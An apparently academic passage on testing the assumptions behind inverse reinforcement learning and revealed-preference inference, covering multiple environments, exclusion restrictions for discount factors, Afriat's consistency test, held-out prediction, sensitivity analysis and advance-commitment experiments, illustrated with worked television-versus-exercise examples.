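The simplest thing to hold constant across environments is the reward. In the earlier example with 100 states and 5 actions, a policy has 400 independent probabilities and the reward has 500 values, so some reward always fits. A second environment adds another 400 probabilities. If the person wants the same things in both environments, and the environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant, then only 499 free values are available to fit 800 probabilities. This leaves 301 extra conditions, which makes the model what economists call overidentified. The behaviour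 must satisfy these conditions if the planner is right, and would almost certainly violate them if the policies were arbitrary.

Cao and colleagues use these equations to identify the reward from two environments. There are 500 equations, one for each state and action, and 200 unknown state values. If no set of values solves them all, the observer can reject the assumptions.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose any environments can identify an optimal agent's reward on d states to within an error of ε, using a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Any further environments can be used to test the assumptions. These are easy to obtain for simulated robots because researchers already vary the friction and masses of objects in simulators, as Rolland and colleagues note. It is harder to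 change a person's circumstances without changing what the person wants.

Testing in more environments doesn't help if the planner's error stays hidden in all of them. In the television example, varying the delay before the benefits of exercise never exposes the observer's mistake, but making the benefits immediate does.

A rejection also doesn't show which assumption failed. The planner, the discount factor or the beliefs attributed to the person may be wrong, or the person may have come to like television less between the two experiments. And some different planners make identical predictions in every environment. Kang proved that maximum causal entropy matches Rust's taste shocks for any transition probabilities, so evidence against one is evidence against both.

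### Variables that affect only the future

Economists can seldom put people in a new environment, so they look for a variable that changes naturally and affects the rewards people can expect later but not the reward they get now. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) calls the assumption that a variable works this way an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the variable from the present reward. If people respond to such a variable, they must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

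For example, suppose someone decides every Friday whether to buy a Saturday pass to an outdoor pool. The forecast is reliable and doesn't affect the experience of buying the pass. If they have a pass, they either swim on Saturday or stay at home, and staying at home is worth zero. When they have a pass, they swim on 90% of sunny Saturdays and 50% of wet ones.

Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, the value of having the pass on Saturday is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying at home. This value is 2.30 when it is sunny and 0.69 when it is wet, a difference of 1.61, so a sunny forecast should raise the log-odds of buying a pass by γ × 1.61. A rise of 1.45 implies a discount factor of 0.9, and a rise of 0.40 implies 0.25. A rise of 2 would require a discount factor of 1.24, so the observer could reject the assumption that this person discounts the future and chooses by this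 formula.

Magnac and Thesmar showed that an exclusion restriction could determine the discount factor, but their restriction applied to a quantity that combined present and later rewards. Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), apply the restriction to the present reward alone, which is easier to defend. Each restriction then gives one equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. In the pool example, the equation is a simple proportion because nothing happens after Saturday. In longer problems, the value of each future state also depends on the discount factor, so the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord prove that the number of solutions is finite, but that one restriction does not always identify the right one. If two restrictions had no solution in common, the model would be rejected.

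Present bias requires a second number, for the extra weight on immediate rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two restrictions to find both numbers. In a task with three periods, the response to an excluded variable in the second period shows how much the person cares about the next period. The response in the first period also depends on a longer delay, which helps separate present bias from the ordinary discount rate. For any pair of numbers that satisfies both restrictions, some rewards fit the choices perfectly, so a test again needs at least one more restriction.

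Yao and colleagues (2012) used a similar idea in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*. They followed mobile phone customers who moved from paying by the minute to a plan with an allowance. Under the first plan, a call today doesn't affect the price of a call next week, so usage shows how much people value calls. Under the second, people have to think ahead. They estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90, while researchers typically assumed 0.995. At 0.90, a reward a year away has less than half a percent of its full weight, compared with 77% at 0.995.

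These estimates still depend on other assumptions. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, applied studies that use exclusion restrictions also assume, for example, a formula for the reward. The exclusion restriction may also be wrong. If a sunny forecast puts the person in a good mood on Friday and they spend more freely, the observer will mistake the mood for patience.

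### Tests of consistency

Researchers can also test whether someone is maximising anything without working out what. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to do this for purchases. Suppose a shopper buys one coffee and two teas in a week when coffee costs £1 and tea costs £2. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea. Each week they spend £5 when the other week's basket would have cost £4. If they prefer more to less, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain this, because each week they could have bought the other basket and had £1 left for something extra.

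Afriat proved that if a shopper's purchases contain no contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles, then some utility function explains all of them. The test assumes that the shopper's tastes stay constant while prices and budgets change, and it can rule out perfect optimisation for every possible reward at once.

Few people pass perfectly, so researchers usually measure how badly they fail. One common score is the fraction to which every budget would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. The shopper above scores about 0.8. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 budget decisions each, and the average score was about 0.88. This is evidence against a perfect optimiser, but a Boltzmann-rational agent would also sometimes contradict itself.

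Passing the consistency test is weak evidence that people choose what is good for them. Someone who gives in to every craving can be perfectly consistent. So can someone who always picks the worst basket that uses up the budget, if we describe them as wanting that basket.

Caplin and Dean extended this approach to people with limited attention in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015). The experimenter knows what each answer pays and records how often the person gives it when it is right and when it is wrong. A person who makes the best use of what they notice could not do better by replacing one answer with another every time they give it, or by moving their attention between tasks. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when a correct answer pays £1 and 70% of the time when it pays £10. They earn £7.80 on average from one question of each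 kind, and would earn £8.70 if they swapped how much attention they gave each. However hard they find it to pay attention, they would do better to swap, because the total attention would be the same.

Caplin and Dean's test matters for the softmax because costly attention is one proposed reason for it. Rawat and Rust cite Matějka and McKay's proof that people make single choices by a softmax formula if the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces their uncertainty. If someone fails the test, costly attention can't explain their choices, even if a softmax fits them.

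### Predicting new behaviour

An observer can guard against overfitting by testing the model on choices held back from the fitting. But if those choices come from the same environment as the fitted ones, the test can't show whether the assumed planner is correct, since any method that learned the policy would predict them equally well.

The Pittsburgh taxi data provided a harder test because each destination is in effect a new environment, and the same feature weights had to work for all of them. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model scored nearly 80%, a model closer to Boltzmann rationality about 77%, and a margin method about 75%. The features and planners together therefore predict well, but because the scores are so close, the taxi data are only weak evidence of which planner is right.

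A posterior predictive check can reveal specific ways in which a model fails. The observer draws rewards from the posterior distribution, simulates a record of behaviour from each, and compares these with the real record on a feature that the fitting didn't force to match. The person described earlier watches television on 96% of winter evenings and 50% of summer ones. A planner with a constant reward fits the 73% average perfectly. But in simulated records with 90 evenings of each season, the two shares would typically differ by about 7 percentage points, while the real difference is 46. The observer can therefore reject the constant reward, but not the softmax, because a softmax planner with separate rewards for summer and winter would fit.

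Changing the environment is also the best way to test a simplicity prior, because the candidate rewards all fit the old behaviour equally well. In the earlier broken-television example, the reward with the smallest L1 norm predicted exercise on 50% of evenings, while the true rewards led to exercise on 86%. About a dozen evenings would usually be enough to reject the 50% prediction.

Rawat and Rust describe a test of this kind by Fu and colleagues, who used two methods that learn from demonstrations to train agents to control a simulated four-legged ant. They then disabled two of the ant's legs. The first method learned a signal that depended on how often the demonstrator visited each situation, and its agent failed completely. The second was designed to separate the reward from the effects of shaping, and its agent learned a new way to crawl. This is good evidence for the second method's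 structure in a task where a programmer wrote the reward.

Businesses could do the same with people. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust also describe, inferred what readers of serialised fiction want from each episode by assuming that giving up on a story is worth zero. They calculated that a platform would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. Trying these prices on randomly chosen readers would test both the inferred rewards and the business plan.

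Success in one new environment doesn't guarantee success in the next. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments will always magnify small errors in a reward, so they don't try to bound the loss from acting on an inferred reward in an unknown environment. A test also needs choices that affect the thing whose reward is in question. If nothing a person does can affect their sister's health, no experiment on their choices will show whether a prior was right to set the reward for her health to zero.

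### Tasks in which the experimenter sets the reward

If the experimenter sets what each outcome pays, the reward is known, and the planner's predictions can be compared directly with behaviour. Suppose one button pays a unit more than another and the person presses it 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so under Boltzmann rationality β is 1 if pay is all that matters. The model then predicts 88% when the difference is two units and 95% when it is three. If the person levels off at 80%, no value of β fits all the choices, so the formula is wrong.

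Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies that used human demonstrations in tasks with known rewards to estimate parts of a planner, such as the constant β or the person's beliefs about what their actions do. In one, Milliken and Hollinger estimated people's driving skill using the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Researchers could use the same data to test the planner by estimating its parameters in some tasks and predicting behaviour in others.

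For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which of over 50 design choices matter when a machine learns to imitate demonstrations. They found that artificial demonstrations were a poor substitute for human ones, and warn that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may do badly with human ones. Skalse and Abate cite this as evidence that people differ observably from the standard planners. That seems right, but the study measured how well agents imitated, so it doesn't show how the differences would affect an inferred reward.

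Paid participants may care about things other than money, such as finishing early or pleasing the experimenter, and these could easily matter more to them than a payment of a few pence. A planner that passes in the laboratory may still fail elsewhere, as with the person who was patient about money but not about exercise.

### Demonstrators with planted biases

Researchers can test the inference with a simulated demonstrator. They choose a reward, give the demonstrator a known bias, generate its behaviour and check whether the method recovers the reward.

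The most informative tests vary the strength of the bias. To simulate people who overestimate their control over events, Hong and colleagues suggest raising every transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If a move has two possible results and succeeds 70% of the time, the demonstrator thinks it succeeds 84% of the time at n = 2 and 99% at n = 5. At n = 1 there is no bias, so a method that fails there has some other problem.

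These tests can show that a method fails, but not that it works on people. The small biases that Hong and colleagues planted did little damage to inference, while the biases that Chan and colleagues planted made it worse than guessing. Which result applies to a person depends on that person's biases.

### Repeating the inference with other assumptions

An observer who can't run any of these experiments can still use sensitivity analysis to check how much their conclusion depends on their assumptions. In the table, four observers with different assumptions have all seen the person choose television on 73% of evenings. The last column shows how the activities compare under ordinary discounting at 0.9, assuming that exercise always works.

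| What the observer assumes | Rewards that fit | Smallest L1 norm | When exercise is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person discounts at 0.9 | x − 0.9y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | Never |
| The person gives the next step a weight of 0.25 | x − 0.25y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | If y is above 1.54 |
| The person thinks exercise works half the time | x − 0.45y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | If y is above 2.22 |
| The person ignores the future | x = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | If y is above 1.11 |

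An observer who tried all four planners but kept the L1 penalty would conclude every time that television is worth 1 and exercise is worth nothing. This agreement comes entirely from the penalty, so it doesn't show that the result is robust, and the recommendation to watch television is wrong for the person in the example. The observer has to vary the prior as well as the planner, and ideally report every reward that fits instead of one.

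Rawat and Rust cite work by van der Laan and colleagues and by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies predictions on which all the compatible rewards agree. A conclusion may therefore be secure even if the reward is not, so it makes sense to check the particular conclusion that somebody wants to act on. Agreement among a few planners is still weak evidence, since they could all leave out the same bias.

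### Letting the person decide in advance

One experiment would have caught the mistake in the television example quickly. Suppose the person chooses the evening's activity one step earlier and can't change their mind. Television is then one step away and exercise two. An ordinary discounter multiplies everything by another 0.9, so the log-odds of television become

0.9x − 0.81y = 0.9 × (x − 0.9y) = 0.9

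and the observer predicts television 71% of the time. This prediction is the same for every reward on the line x − 0.9y = 1, so the observer needn't know the reward, and a simplicity prior makes no difference. It is also the same for someone who discounts normally but wrongly thinks that exercise seldom works.

The present-biased person behaves differently, because neither activity is immediate any more. The log-odds become

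0.25 × 1.5 − 0.225 × 2 = −0.075

and the person chooses television only 48% of the time.

About 26 such choices would be enough to detect the error. If the person picked television 14 times or fewer, the observer could reject ordinary discounting at 0.9. This rule would wrongly reject that hypothesis for an ordinary discounter less than 5% of the time and correctly reject it for this present-biased person nearly 80% of the time.

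A more cautious observer might also doubt the discount factor of 0.9. For any constant discount factor γ, the evening choices imply that x − γy = 1, so the advance choices have log-odds of γ. Since γ is between 0 and 1, the predicted share of television is between 50% and 73%. The observer now has to distinguish 48.1% from 50%. For the same error rates, this takes about 4,400 choices (12 years of evenings), about 170 times as many as when γ was assumed to be 0.9. Allowing for a different amount of noise in the advance choices leads to the same lower limit of 50%.

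A better experiment would make exercise worth 4 instead of 2. The person would then choose television 62% of the time in the evening but only 37% in advance. Ruling out every constant discount factor would take about 90 advance choices, plus about 100 evening choices to confirm that television is still the more common choice in the evening.

The advance choice also helps to measure the bias. Let b be the weight on a reward one step away and 0.9b the weight on a reward two steps away. Together with the earlier experiment in which exercise pays off at once, there are three equations:

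x − by = 1

x − y = −0.5

b(x − 0.9y) = −0.075

They have two solutions. The true one is b = 0.25, x = 1.5 and y = 2, and the other is b = 0.6, x = 3.25 and y = 3.75. Abbring and Daljord found the same difficulty with discount factors. Delaying the benefit of exercise by one more step would distinguish the two solutions, because the first then predicts television on 74% of evenings and the second on 77%. But the helper may not need to know which is true, since exercise is better for the person in both.

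In a related field experiment, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), a bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account that restricted access to their own savings and paid no extra interest. A perfectly rational person who discounts the future in the ordinary way would have no reason to accept, but 202 clients (28%) did.

The 28% acceptance rate alone doesn't reject the noisy planners, because a Boltzmann-rational client with β = 1 would accept that often if the restriction reduced their reward by about 0.9 units. Better evidence is that women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were significantly more likely to open the account. Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, but one would expect it if some of the women knew about their own present bias.

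A defender of ordinary discounting could still say that these clients enjoyed feeling prudent, or that the person in the example enjoys planning to exercise. Deciding in advance is a new action, and an unrestricted reward function can assign it whatever reward fits the result. The experiment therefore tests ordinary discounting only if the observer assumes that committing in advance carries no reward of its own. That assumption is usually plausible, but the choices themselves can't confirm it.

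### What no behavioural test can reach

All these tests compare what a planner-reward pair predicts with what a person does. They cannot distinguish a pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's negated version, which reverses both the planner and the reward, because the two make the same predictions in every environment. For example, someone who dislikes television by 1.5 and exercise by 2, and whose present-biased planner favours the worse option, will choose television as often as someone with the original pair: 73% of the time in the evening, 38% when the benefit of exercise is immediate and 48% when choosing in advance.

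Paying people in an experiment does not by itself show that they aren't choosing the worst option. Behaviour that looks like trying to win money fits equally well with disliking money and being very bad at avoiding it. We rule that out because we already believe that people want to be paid, and the experimenter has to assume this beforehand.
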